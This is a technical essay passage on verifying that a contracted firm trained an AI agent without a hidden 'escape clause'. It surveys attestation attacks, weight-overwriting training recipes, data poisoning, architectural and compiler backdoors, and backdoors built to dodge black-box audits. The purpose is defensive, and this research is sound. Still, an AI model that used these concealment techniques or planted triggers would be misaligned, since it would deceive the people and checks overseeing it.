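Nobody can tell from outside a computer which program it is running. *Attestation*, a signed statement by a chip about which code it ran, is meant to solve this. The code runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area that even the computer's operator should be unable to read or change. Chip makers sell this feature as confidential computing. It works roughly as follows:

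1. The manufacturer puts a private key in the chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the machine starts, each piece of software hashes the next piece before launching it. The chip adds each hash to a running value, mᵢ = H(mᵢ₋₁ ∘ H(cᵢ)), where cᵢ is the i-th piece of software, H is a hash function and ∘ joins strings.
3. B sends the chip a fresh random number, so that A can't answer with an old report.
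4. The chip signs the final value of m together with B's number.
5. B checks the signature and the certificate, then compares m with the value it calculated from the agreed software.

If A alters the third piece of software, m₃ changes and so does every later value. A can't feasibly find another piece of software that brings the running value back to what B expects.

The training program can then hash the data, the seed and the final weights, and sign the hashes with a key that the attestation covers. B learns that this code, given these inputs, produced weights with this hash. B doesn't need to see the data or repeat any training steps.

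B could also use attestation to check which network answers its messages. If A runs the agent in a second TEE, B can compare the hash of the deployed weights with the one from training, and check the system prompt in the same way. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes such a comparison for countries that evaluate each other's models and want to be sure they are testing the right ones.

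A can still switch the machine off and restart it, so the firms should fix the seed beforehand by a joint coin flip, and the program should accept no other seed.

### The cost of encrypted links

Confidential computing slows a machine down mainly when data enter or leave the chip, because the system has to encrypt them. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) reports a slowdown of less than 7% for typical queries to language models. The slowdown was almost zero for larger models and longer texts, because the chip spent most of its time calculating.

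Training on several chips is much harder, because they have to exchange gradients at every step. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that a step on four protected chips took eight times as long on average as on unprotected ones, and 41.6 times as long in the worst case. NVIDIA's later Blackwell chips encrypt the links between chips in hardware, and the company advertises nearly the same speed as without encryption.

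Even a slowdown by a factor of 41.6 is far below the factor of about 1,000 for cryptographic proofs of fine-tuning. If A's network fits on one chip, there are no gradients to exchange between chips, so the slowdown should be small.

### What the machine's owner can do

Unlike ordinary hackers, A can open the machine. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the security company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. Using equipment that cost less than $1,000, they observed the encrypted traffic between a server's processor and its memory and recovered keys that Intel processors use to sign attestations. They could then forge attestations and make AI workloads appear to be protected by NVIDIA's confidential computing when they weren't. Weeks earlier, another group had attacked an older type of memory with a device that cost about $50. Intel and AMD don't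 claim that their confidential computing features withstand such physical attacks.

Some attacks don't require opening the machine. In January 2026, researchers at the German security institute CISPA disclosed StackWarp, a flaw in AMD processors that lets a server's administrator interfere with programs inside the protected area. AMD has released a fix.

An escape clause worth $1 million would easily justify equipment costing $1,000, and B couldn't tell a forged attestation from a genuine one. The chip maker can revoke a stolen key only after learning of the theft, which A has every reason to hide. Attestation alone therefore gives B little protection against a determined A if the machine is on A's premises. It does help against an engineer or contractor who can change the software but can't get at the hardware.

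### A data centre that neither firm controls

The firms can make physical attacks harder by keeping the machine where neither firm can access it alone. Scher and Thiergart describe a similar arrangement for states, using a data centre that every party trusts to keep sensitive information secure. Each country would train in its own data centres and declare what it had done, and a verifier would repeat parts of the declared work in the trusted one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes building small trusted clusters for this purpose.

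States would repeat only part of the work because they can't move a whole AI industry into one supervised building. A and B have a much smaller task. If A is fine-tuning an existing model, they may be able to do the entire run in the trusted cluster, so B wouldn't have to sample steps or set a tolerance. They could proceed like this:

1. They buy ordinary machines from a supplier that doesn't know who will use them.
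2. Representatives of both firms install the agreed software and seal the machines.
3. A loads its encrypted data, which B's representatives can't read.
4. The firms draw the seed jointly and start the run.
5. The machine releases a hash of the final weights, which both firms record.

A also has to worry about B at every step. If B's representative had access to the machine alone, B could steal A's data or plant its own trigger.

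The firms also have to control what passes in and out of the room. Scher and Thiergart discuss limiting the bandwidth between groups of chips. For instance, 128 chips could have fast links to one another but only a slow link to the outside, fast enough for the text a model writes but too slow for the gradients of a distributed training run. A and B could keep the trained agent in the room behind such a link. At one megabit per second, copying out a 100-gigabyte model would take about nine days. But a ten-megabyte file, enough for a small add-on matrix, could enter in 80 seconds, so the firms also need to block incoming files.

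A supervised room could also help with data that A won't show to B. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a mutually trusted AI system could evaluate a model and reveal only the result. Such a system could also read A's negotiation records inside the room, look for examples in which an odd pattern precedes a broken promise, and tell B only whether the data passed. Scher and Thiergart caution that this approach depends on favourable developments in AI. The firms would also have to trust whoever trained the system, since it could have its own trigger that makes it overlook certain examples.

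### Code that overwrites the weights

A sealed room and a genuine attestation don't help if the agreed code itself plants the trigger. Baker and colleagues list code and data designed to evade partial replay as an unsolved problem. A could write a training program that appears to update the weights but replaces them.

Trainers sometimes add a term to the update that stops a network from drifting too far from an earlier version:

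W′ = W − η(G + λ(W − W*))

Here W denotes the current weights, G the gradient, η the learning rate and W* the weights of the earlier version. The number λ sets how strongly the update pulls the network back towards W*. If A chooses λ so that ηλ = 1, the formula becomes

W′ = W* − ηG

and the old weights vanish. If W* contains a trigger, one step is enough to install it.

B would probably notice such an extreme setting, but A can make the change more gradually. With ηλ = 0.01, each step removes 1% of the remaining gap between W and W*, apart from the effect of the gradients. After 500 steps, only 0.7% of the gap is left. Because A has followed the recipe exactly, replay would confirm every step, and attestation would confirm that the agreed program ran. A cryptographic proof or a run in MPC would also pass.

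B should therefore reject any recipe that reads a second set of weights whose origin it can't check. A might instead hide the replacement weights in the training data, for example in the last digits of prices. At two bytes per weight, a network with a billion weights takes up about two gigabytes, which would be hard to hide in a small dataset. An adapter with 131,000 weights, like the one Xie and colleagues trained in MPC, takes up only about 260 kilobytes. To use hidden weights, however, the training program would need instructions for extracting them from the data. The safest course is to use a widely reviewed open-source training program and let A change only a short list of settings.

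Companies may find it hard to open their code that far. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports on a pilot in which an evaluator and a developer used a trusted execution environment to test Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Both sides had to approve the program before it could run, and they decided in advance who would receive the result. The developer could redact parts of the code, but the redacted parts could call only methods from an approved list, none of which had network access. The evaluator could therefore approve code it couldn't read and still know that the code wouldn't leak its test questions.

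The pilot did not fully implement this design because rebuilding the model entirely from open-source layers proved too much work. Some proprietary code remained that the evaluator could neither inspect nor restrict to approved methods. B would need even more access than the design allows, because code can plant a trigger without using the network. Blacked-out training code could contain the overwriting formula while calling only permitted arithmetic.

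### Tools designed for treaties

Researchers working on treaties have proposed several devices for data centres that one side controls. One, a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), puts a secure processor beside each AI chip, in an enclosure that could destroy the chip if it detects tampering. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory, including the weights, and a verifier could compare these with the declared run.

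Snapshots would strengthen the replay methods because A couldn't hand over checkpoints from a run that never took place on the chip. But a snapshot shows only what the weights were at that moment, so B would still have to repeat the steps between two snapshots to find an edit.

Network taps would record the data chips exchange. When each chip trains a copy of the model on different examples, those data include the gradients, which would give B evidence about every update. The taps wouldn't record a change that A makes locally to every copy. Baker and colleagues still consider it an open problem how to show from such recordings that a cluster ran only the declared work.

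Power meters and similar sensors can help inspectors estimate how much computing a data centre does. Inspectors would then try to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. A thousand chips provide 2.16 million chip-hours in 90 days. If inspectors can account for 99% of them, 21,600 remain, far too few to repeat a training run that used most of the total.

For an escape clause, that remainder is enormous. Suppose A trains a model with 100 billion weights on a thousand poisoned examples of 500 tokens each. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight and token:

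6 × 10¹¹ × 5 × 10⁵ = 3 × 10¹⁷ operations

At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, that takes one chip about 12 minutes, which no power meter would detect among millions of chip-hours.

Whistleblowers also help less against an escape clause than against a secret data centre, because the data centre takes a large workforce to build, while one or two engineers could plant the clause. If each person who knew about a violation had an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 99.4% with 100 people but only about 10% with two.

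The table gives readiness estimates from Scher and Thiergart (November 2024) and Baker and colleagues (2025). Both groups were considering possible cheating by well-resourced states.

| Tool | Estimated readiness | Main difficulty they name |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing | Minimal versions for model evaluations available soon (Scher and Thiergart) | Existing chips may not withstand attacks by states |
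| FlexHEG | One version possible in under two years, then fitted to existing chips (Scher and Thiergart) | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chip |
| Network taps | Suitable devices still to be found or built (Baker and colleagues) | Analysing the recorded data |
| Mutually trusted data centres | Development must start early (Scher and Thiergart) | Finding infrastructure that both sides trust |
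| Power and other sensors | Sensors and models of normal use still needed (Baker and colleagues) | Code and data that fool replay |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Largely ready (Baker and colleagues) | Depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices |

Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until research and infrastructure improve substantially. A supply firm has fewer resources than a state, but TEE.fail shows that some attacks are cheap enough for a firm.

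### Whom B would have to trust

Supervised hardware needs far less computation than proofs or MPC. The firms train once, on ordinary chips, and B gets assurance about every step. If somebody defeats the supervision, though, B may have no evidence of it. A could produce a false attestation with one stolen key, whereas a false cryptographic proof would require it to break a well-studied assumption or find an error in the proof system.

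The chip maker could also issue a certificate for a key that it had given to A, or build a chip that runs something other than the software it reports. Baker and colleagues count untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of chip-based checks. They propose scanning the finished hardware and comparing it with the published design, but how to make that comparison is still an open problem.

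A and B could depend less on any one manufacturer by training twice. Each firm would choose a machine from a different manufacturer, and both machines would run the same recipe with the same seed in the sealed room. If the final hashes matched, the hardware could have introduced a trigger only if both machines had made the same change. The hashes would match only if the results agreed to the last digit, which training in whole numbers should make possible. The second run would double the computation, but the total would still be much less than a proof would require.

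The guards and technicians are harder to duplicate. A technician who gives A's engineer a short time alone with the machine could defeat all the other precautions. The firms can require a representative from each side to be there whenever someone enters, and can use seals that both sides have signed. This wouldn't help if A bribed B's representative, so B should rotate its representatives and choose them at short notice.

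B should also insist that the machine keep an encrypted training log in the sealed room. If researchers later find a flaw in the chip, the firms can use the log to replay the run on different hardware. Without a log, B could only ask A to train a new network, and by then B may have relied on the old one for months.

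## What faithful training leaves open

Suppose every safeguard works perfectly. A and B have agreed on the code and data and drawn the seed jointly, and B holds a proof that A carried out every update correctly. B then knows that the final weights are exactly what the agreed code and data produce from that seed, but not whether the resulting agent is honest or will still be honest once A deploys it.

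### Poisoned examples in data that B accepted

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a trigger in a language model. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per weight, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered throughout. Each poisoned document began with normal text, followed by a trigger phrase and random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the phrase. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half as much and twice as much text. With three seeds per setting, they trained 72 models in total.

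A hundred documents were too few, but 250 were enough at every model size. This held even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text for the model with 13 billion weights.

Gibberish is easy to teach and to notice. But Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them, and the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data. This behavior is close to an escape clause, since the model keeps a rule until the trigger appears.

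B therefore can't rely on its own clean data to dilute A's. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) even found in *Homeopathic Learning* that poisoned examples with little effect on their own can create a backdoor once someone adds similar clean ones. Screening also has limits. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass a safety monitor and still make a small model misaligned.

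Banerjee and Aarne point out that finding so few documents by sampling gets harder as datasets grow. If all documents were as long as the poisoned ones, the largest training set would contain about 155 million. A 1% sample would have a 92% chance of including at least one of the 250 poisoned documents, but B would have to examine 1.5 million documents. An AI model could read the whole training set. If it had a tenth as many weights as the model in training, this would take about a thirtieth of the computation used for training. For fine-tuning, A might supply only 10,000 negotiations, and B could have a model read each one several times.

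Poisoned examples are hard to recognise because a cancelled order looks normal on its own. The trigger may not even be in the text. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes language models that change their behaviour once the input exceeds a certain length, and A could easily prolong a negotiation to reach that length.

### Can B work out the trigger from examples?

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that a trigger planted only through the labels of training examples can't be as well hidden as the cryptographic triggers. Let V be the rule that decides what counts as a trigger, with V(x) = 1 if the input x is one and V(x) = 0 if not. The attacker trains the network on a sample

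S = {(x₁, V(x₁)), …, (xₘ, V(xₘ))}

in which the label determines whether the example shows the normal response or the attacker's. Now define

h(x) = 1 if the network Train(S) gives the attacker's response to x, and 0 otherwise.

If the attack succeeded, h is almost the same as V. If the network misses a share ε₁ of triggers and reacts wrongly to a share ε₀ of other inputs, h is wrong on at most a share max(ε₀, ε₁) of inputs. The training run therefore learned V from m labelled examples, and a defender with m examples of its own can repeat the run and expect a similarly accurate copy of V.

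If a network can learn the attacker's rule through efficient training, the defender can learn it that way too. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, as a check with a secret cryptographic key would be, the attacker can't install it with poisoned examples.

Kaneko also limits how many examples a defender needs if it uses a learning method of its own:

m = O((d · log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε)

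Here ε is the permitted error rate, δ the permitted chance of failure, and d the VC dimension, a measure of how many different rules the defender's network can express. This requires a network that can express V and an efficient way to train it. For large language models, d is so big that the formula gives little practical guidance, so the argument about repeating the attacker's procedure is more useful.

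That argument also has conditions. V must affect training only through the labels, so the architecture, settings, starting weights and random choices can't depend on it. The training inputs must come from the same distribution as the inputs later used to judge the trigger. The defender must know the training procedure and see the weights and everything that goes into the network, and the network must apply V itself without calling an outside server. The defender also needs representative examples, labelled as triggers or non-triggers.

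Verified training helps B meet several of these conditions. The joint coin flip makes the random choices independent of V, and the proof shows that A didn't write V into the weights directly. But A still chooses the data and may have designed the inputs around a secret key, a case the theorem doesn't cover.

Kaneko tested the dilemma on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, each number was multiplied by a secret factor, and the list was a trigger if the sum of the products left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. The attacker trained a model to give a fixed reply to triggers, and the defender trained the same base model to say whether a list was a trigger. The table shows both models' accuracy on new lists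 when the base model was Gemma-2-9B. Guessing gives 50%.

| Trigger examples | Easy rule, attacker | Easy rule, defender | Hard rule, attacker | Hard rule, defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 50% | 50% | 51% |
| 100 | 62% | 59% | 51% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 83% | 79% | 51% | 52% |
| 10,000 | 94% | 93% | 51% | 50% |

After training on 10,000 examples of the hard rule, the models classified 82% to 87% of their training lists correctly but did no better than chance on new ones. That might be enough for A, because one memorised trigger can cancel one order. But a memorised trigger would have to appear in the data that B holds.

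In another experiment, the trigger consisted of one to ten strings that all had to appear in the input. With correct labels, the defender needed about as many examples as the attacker. Kaneko then gave the defender only the backdoored model and an existing tool that searches it for likely triggers. This worked with up to eight strings, though it took more examples, but mostly failed with ten. Once it had labelled examples, the defender had no particular difficulty with three published attacks, which hide the trigger in sentence structure, writing style or word choice. Its average accuracy was 80% to 88%, compared with 79% to 90% for the attacker.

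### Searching the data instead of the weights

These results suggest an argument for joint training. If A can no longer tamper with the random numbers or the weights, it has to plant its trigger through material that B can also examine. B's search for the trigger might then succeed, whereas without joint training it may be provably hopeless.

However, the theorem assumes that B already has labelled examples. A's dataset may contain examples of the trigger, but nothing marks them as such. B could collect every negotiation in which the seller departs from the agreed terms and train a simple model to predict those departures. If the last digits of the price predicted them well, B would have found the trigger. B could also reject any example of a departure that the contract doesn't allow, which would make this kind of trigger much harder to teach.

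*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) provides some evidence that it is better to look in the training data than at the model's answers. Lamerton and Roger fine-tuned Qwen models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights to encourage extreme actions in favour of one politician, but only when the user already held extreme views that would benefit that politician. The models did so in about 70% of the test conversations that met this condition, and in at most 2.5% of similar ones that didn't.

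Auditors who could only question the models tried five techniques, with 30 attempts for each technique and model. They found nothing unless they knew which politician to ask about, even when they knew the condition. When they had the politician's name, the most successful technique worked in 17% of attempts on one model and less often on the others. An automated auditing agent couldn't reliably tell the altered models from the originals either.

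Lamerton and Roger also had an AI monitor rate random samples of 100 training conversations for signs of trouble. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, seven conversations received the highest rating, and five of them were poisoned. At 6.25%, three out of five were poisoned, and at 3.125%, one out of three. These counts are small, and in the first sample the monitor gave the highest rating to only about 40% of the expected number of poisoned conversations. The poisoned conversations also encouraged violence and sabotage, which are much easier to notice than a cancelled order. The study didn't test any method that examines the weights, so it can't show that searching the data works better than inspecting the weights.

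The strongest evidence against relying on the data comes from *Phantom Transfer* by Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026). They instructed a language model to love a chosen subject, such as the United Kingdom, and had it write short answers to everyday questions. They then removed every answer that mentioned the subject or showed any detectable fondness for it. Other models trained on the remaining answers still named the subject as their favourite far more often than models trained on clean answers. In earlier experiments, as Anthropic describes them, traits passed through innocent-looking data only when both models came from the same base model. Draganov and colleagues achieved the effect across model families, and could also make it depend on a passphrase.

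None of the 11 defences tested on the data reliably stopped the attack. One used an AI judge that was told the subject and the method, and another had a different model rephrase every answer. Audits of the finished models sometimes detected the attack, though less often when it depended on a passphrase. A could use the method to create an agent that favours A's interests when it is given a certain phrase. Nothing in the data would show this behaviour, so B would have no labelled examples to learn from.

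Most of these datasets contained only poisoned answers, and the attack depended on the proportion of poisoned answers rather than their number. Adding clean data would weaken this attack, but it wouldn't help against the one Souly and colleagues tested.

B could also protect itself better by checking how the data were produced than by reading the answers. The poisoned data differed from the clean data in the instruction given to the model that wrote them, so A and B could agree on that model and its instructions, then generate the data inside the verified process. Data from real negotiations have no model or instructions to agree on, so B would need records of where they came from, ideally ones that A's customers or a bank could confirm.

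The argument for joint training holds in part. Joint training stops A from using cryptography to hide an escape clause and gives B something it can search, but nobody has shown that B will recognise an escape clause if it finds one.

### Triggers in the architecture and the compiler

A trigger can also be part of the formula that training adjusts. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) gives an example for models that process images and text:

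φ̃(x) = φ(x) + T(x) · s

φ(x) stands for the numbers that one layer normally passes on. T(x) is 1 if the input contains the trigger and 0 otherwise, and s is a fixed list of numbers that pushes the model towards the attacker's goal. Without the trigger, the added term is zero and the model behaves exactly as it would have without the change.

Training from scratch doesn't remove a trigger built into a model's architecture. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022), the researchers planted triggers in an image classifier by three methods, then reset all the weights and retrained the classifier on photographs of faces. This removed the two triggers stored in the weights, but the one in the architecture survived and made the classifier label every face as Will Smith.

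A proof of training would pass, because the altered architecture is part of the agreed recipe. But an architecture is far smaller than billions of weights, and people can read it. B could insist on a published architecture and have an expert check every departure from it.

B also has to check the compiler, the software that translates a network into instructions for a particular chip. *ImpNet* (2022) presents a malicious compiler that adds a trigger during translation. The trigger is only in the compiled code, so the hash of the weights still matches. According to the survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), the security company Protect AI has found the first confirmed cases outside the laboratory. The firms could each compile the network with the same trusted compiler and compare the results, then have the chip attest to the compiled program as well as the weights.

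Even a compiler that nobody has tampered with can activate a trigger. It rearranges calculations to make them faster, which changes the last digits of the results. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, built networks that amplify these tiny differences. In all six networks they tested, the trigger had no effect before compilation and always worked afterwards. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026) uses differences between graphics chips in a similar way.

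Verified training offers some protection here, because both attacks rely on specially prepared networks and A can't insert their weights into a run that B has verified. A would have to get the agreed recipe to produce them.

### An objective and a recipe that only A understands

In reinforcement learning, the objective may itself be a neural network, called a reward model. Developers often train it on pairs of answers, labelled to show which answer people preferred, and then use its scores to train the agent. Kaneko notes that poisoned pairs can plant a trigger this way. The theorem still applies if the trigger rule enters only through the data, because the whole process, from the pairs to the finished agent, counts as one training procedure. But if A supplies a finished reward model, B has another set of weights that may hide a trigger. The firms should therefore train the reward model inside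 the verified process too.

A can prove that it followed the training recipe, but not that an honest expert would have chosen that recipe. B must still judge whether the objective, the data and the settings are sensible. As Goldwasser and colleagues warned, verification is much harder when the trainer also supplies the expertise.

A's specialists may have good reasons for an unusual learning rate, an extra layer or ten thousand simulated negotiations with an odd kind of customer. B's lawyers can't tell those reasons from excuses. If B rejects everything unfamiliar, it gets a worse agent, and if it accepts A's explanations, the proof adds little protection.

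B could hire its own specialists, or the firms could have an independent laboratory write the recipe from a description of what the agent should do. A's expertise would then lose some of its value, and the laboratory could plant a trigger of its own. As a compromise, the firms could start from a standard recipe and let A propose changes one at a time, training with and without each change to see whether it improves the agent. If a change brings no measurable benefit, B can refuse it without understanding it. But a useful change may also carry a trigger, and every comparison requires another training run.

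### Triggers that nobody planted

A network trained without tampering still has weaknesses. Adversarial examples are inputs with small changes that make a network respond wrongly, and researchers have found them in nearly every kind of classifier. Goldwasser and colleagues cite a geometric explanation, in which a change of length about √d is usually enough to move an input with d coordinates across the boundary between two answers. With a planted trigger, a change of length about d^ε can be enough, for some small ε. If d is 10,000 and ε is 0.1, the trigger needs a change of length about 2.5 instead of 100, ignoring constants.

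Anyone who has the weights can search for such inputs with the same mathematics used to train the network, adjusting the input while keeping the weights fixed. Goldwasser and colleagues contrast planted triggers, which need a secret key, with natural ones that anyone might exploit. This distinction is less clear for A and B, because if only A has the weights, A can search much more effectively than B, and a weakness A finds may be as useful to it as one it planted.

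Chen and colleagues found such weaknesses, called natural triggers, in 31 of the 100 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a public repository. They looked for inputs where the model's two highest scores were almost equal, then removed unimportant features until only those that made the compiled model change its answer remained.

Giving B the weights would let it search too, but B could then look for messages that make A's agent grant a discount. Keeping the weights in secret shares would prevent both searches, though the firms could still experiment with the agent's answers.

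Another defence is to make the input less precise. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that averaging a network's answers over several randomly altered copies of an input blocks any trigger, planted or not, that changes the input much less than the random alterations do. If the trigger is a pattern in the last digits of a price, adding a few random cents would probably be enough, and rounding the price would be simpler.

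But if A knows how much noise to expect, it can design the trigger to survive by requiring a larger change or using an error-correcting code. More noise would counter that but also make the agent less accurate. Negotiators also exchange words, and it is harder to add noise to words than to prices without changing what they mean.

### Changes after the verified run

A could wait until B has accepted the proof and then fine-tune the agent. When Lamerton and Roger taught a model with 7 billion weights to answer a fixed phrase with a fixed sentence, the trigger worked every time after 896 training examples. At first, the model also gave that answer to as many as 21% of inputs without the phrase, but this fell to 1% after 16,000 examples. A might therefore give itself away if it stopped training too early, but very little training could still be enough to plant a trigger that rarely fires without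 the phrase.

The hash check on the deployed network would expose the new weights, but only if it covers every message. Otherwise A could keep the verified network for inspections and use another to answer B. The attested machine should therefore sign each message.

A ban on all changes would be easy to enforce, but A may need to update the agent when its products or the law change. Every update then needs agreed data, a new seed and a new proof. Honest updates won't reliably remove an old trigger. In one experiment by Souly and colleagues, a trigger weakened only slowly over at least 1,700 further training steps on clean data. An update could even activate an escape clause. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites work by Gloaguen and colleagues showing that fine-tuning itself can serve as the trigger. B should therefore test the agent again after each update, even one it supervised.

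The software around the network needs the same protection. A program could replace the agent's message before B receives it, or the agent might call a tool on A's server that checks for a secret signal and returns an instruction to cancel. Kaneko excludes such outside servers from the theorem and treats them as a matter of controlling network connections.

A may not need a trigger. If the agreed policy allows the agent to cancel when parts run out, A's stock system can falsely report that the warehouse is empty. The agent would then cancel the order as the policy allows, with the right weights and a valid proof of training. To prevent this, B would need stock figures from a source that A doesn't control, or the right to send someone to count the parts.

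## What each method would cost on a frontier training run

If A builds its agent on a leading language model, B will want the same checks on the run that produced that model. Such a run takes more than a million times as much computation as the GPT-2 run on which Choi and colleagues tested their checks, so a method that seems practical in an experiment may be impractical at that scale.

### A reference run

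*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one of the largest models with downloadable weights. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. The model has 1.6 trillion weights, but only 49 billion are active for each token because it is a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some parts of the network.

Those figures come from the developer, and the rest are estimates. At six operations per active weight and token, the training took

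6 × 4.9 × 10¹⁰ × 3.3 × 10¹³ ≈ 10²⁵ operations

The number of updates depends on the batch size. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) reports raising the batch to 134 million tokens for a model with 400 billion weights. With batches of that size throughout, DeepSeek's run would need about 250,000 updates.

The research institute Epoch AI calculates chip time by dividing a run's total operations by the speed the chip achieves, which is its top speed times the share of that speed the run uses. NVIDIA's H100 chip has a top speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 40% of that speed, the run takes 6.8 million chip-hours, or about 70 days on 4,096 chips, and costs about $20 million at $3 per chip-hour.

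The 40%, the number of chips and the price are assumptions, but the result fits published estimates for Meta's older Llama 3.1 405B. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) put the cost of that run at $60 million to $120 million, for about four times as much computation as the reference run. The largest run known to Epoch AI, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, 50 times as many as the reference run. Most of the costs below would grow by a similar factor for a run of that size.

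### What each method adds

A joint seed requires almost no computation. At one gigabyte per second, B could hash the 3.2 terabytes of starting weights in under an hour and the training tokens in a day and a half.

OVIG's 14.3% overhead for sampled replay comes to $2.9 million. Repeating one stretch of 2,000 updates would occupy 4,096 chips for 13 hours, so every verifier would need access to a large data centre.

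Full replay is cheapest if both sides use the same type of chip. DeepSeek already uses software that makes its calculations repeat bit for bit. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that enforcing this repeatability slows the training of a 7-billion-weight Llama model on eight H100s by 1.6% to 8.2%. At those rates, A would pay up to $1.6 million more for its run, and B would pay $20 million to $22 million for the replay. If the chips differ, the method of Srivastava and colleagues would add $4 million to $8 million to A's costs and cost B $26 million to $34 million.

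Liu and Sharma's signed update records lengthen training by up to 19%, which comes to $3.8 million. The true figure might be lower, because the computation needed to fingerprint the weights doesn't increase with batch size. A 21-column sketch would take about 7 × 10¹³ operations, compared with 4 × 10¹⁹ for the update itself.

For a zero-knowledge proof of every step, the measured time for fine-tuning gives a rough starting point. Xia and colleagues needed 253 seconds to prove an update on 2,048 tokens for a model with 7 billion weights. With seven times as many active weights and 33 trillion tokens, the proof takes

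(253 / 2,048) × 7 × 3.3 × 10¹³ ≈ 2.9 × 10¹³ seconds

That is 7.9 billion chip-hours, or $24 billion if the test chip counts as an H100. The largest data centre in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s and would need about seven months. Baker and colleagues, cited by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, estimate the overhead at 500,000 times the training computation, in which case the proof would cost $10 trillion. Chips deliver about 49% more performance per dollar each year, according to Epoch AI, so cheaper chips alone would take 18 years to bring the $24 billion cost down to $20 million.

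MPC is even further from being practical. Fully fine-tuning RoBERTa-large with it took ten minutes per step for texts of 512 tokens. If each step handled one text, that is 1.2 seconds per token. Even if a token took no longer in a much larger model, 33 trillion tokens would take 1.2 million years, or 300 years with 4,096 computations running in parallel. The training would still be protected only against semi-honest parties.

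Attested hardware could add $140 million to the cost of the run, based on the average eightfold slowdown measured on four protected chips, or almost nothing, based on NVIDIA's claims for its newer ones. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a design from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, relies mainly on network taps instead. It keeps the cost down by re-running only random samples of the recorded work on isolated machines.

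| Method | Largest test | Measured overhead | Extra cost for the reference run | Weakest step in the extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint seed | Independent of model size | Seconds to a day | Negligible | Later stages need random choices too |
| Sampled replay | 4 billion weights | 14.3% | $2.9 million | Noise on thousands of linked chips |
| Full replay, same chips | 7 billion weights, eight chips | 1.6–8.2%, plus a second run | $21–23 million | Exact repetition on thousands of chips |
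| Full replay, different chips | 117 million weights | 1.2–1.4 times for A, 1.3–1.7 for B | $30–42 million | Size of the rounding log |
| Signed update records | 2 billion weights, two chips | Up to 19% | Up to $3.8 million | Going from two chips to thousands |
| Zero-knowledge proof of every step | 13 billion weights, adapter only | About 1,000 times | $24 billion | Going from an adapter to all the weights |
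| MPC | 355 million weights | Ten minutes per step | 300 years on 4,096 parallel systems | Constant time per token |
| Attested hardware | Four chips | Eight times on average | $140 million, or little on newer chips | Speed of encrypted links |

### Proving only a sample

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think cryptographic proofs can become affordable if they cover only samples of the computation. The trainer would publish hashes of intermediate results during the run, while network taps record what the machines send one another. An auditor would later pick a step and some of its numbers, and the trainer would prove it had calculated them correctly. The proof would cover the floating-point arithmetic the chips performed, so A wouldn't have to train in whole numbers.

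They estimate an overhead of 2% to 10% for the trainer, which would be $0.4 million to $2 million here. They think a working prototype is about three years away. The riskiest of their 13 open problems is proving the backward pass for a network with just a million weights. The design doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models like DeepSeek's.

The auditor would sample 4,605 entries from each table of numbers it checks. If at least 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing them all is at most 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 10⁻²⁰. But if A changed one entry in a million, the sample would include a wrong one only about 0.5% of the time, even if the auditor had picked the right step and the right table. The method is therefore much better suited to its first intended use, enforcing limits on total computation, than to finding a small edit.

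### Fourteen petabytes of checkpoints

A common checkpoint format stores each weight as a two-byte working copy and a four-byte precise copy, along with two running averages of four bytes each. That makes 14 bytes per weight. For a model with a trillion weights, such as the one in *Kimi K2* (2025), this gives

10¹² × 14 bytes = 14 terabytes per checkpoint

and 1,000 checkpoints take up 14 petabytes. DeepSeek-V4-Pro would need 22 petabytes. Both developers used forms of Muon, an optimizer that keeps only one running average for most weights, so their real checkpoints are probably closer to 10 bytes per weight.

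If A saves 1,000 evenly spaced checkpoints over 250,000 updates, replaying the 250 updates between one checkpoint and the next costs about $20,000. If A saved only 100 checkpoints of the trillion-weight model, it would store 1.4 petabytes, but each replay would cost about $200,000. Saving a checkpoint after every update would take 3.5 exabytes.

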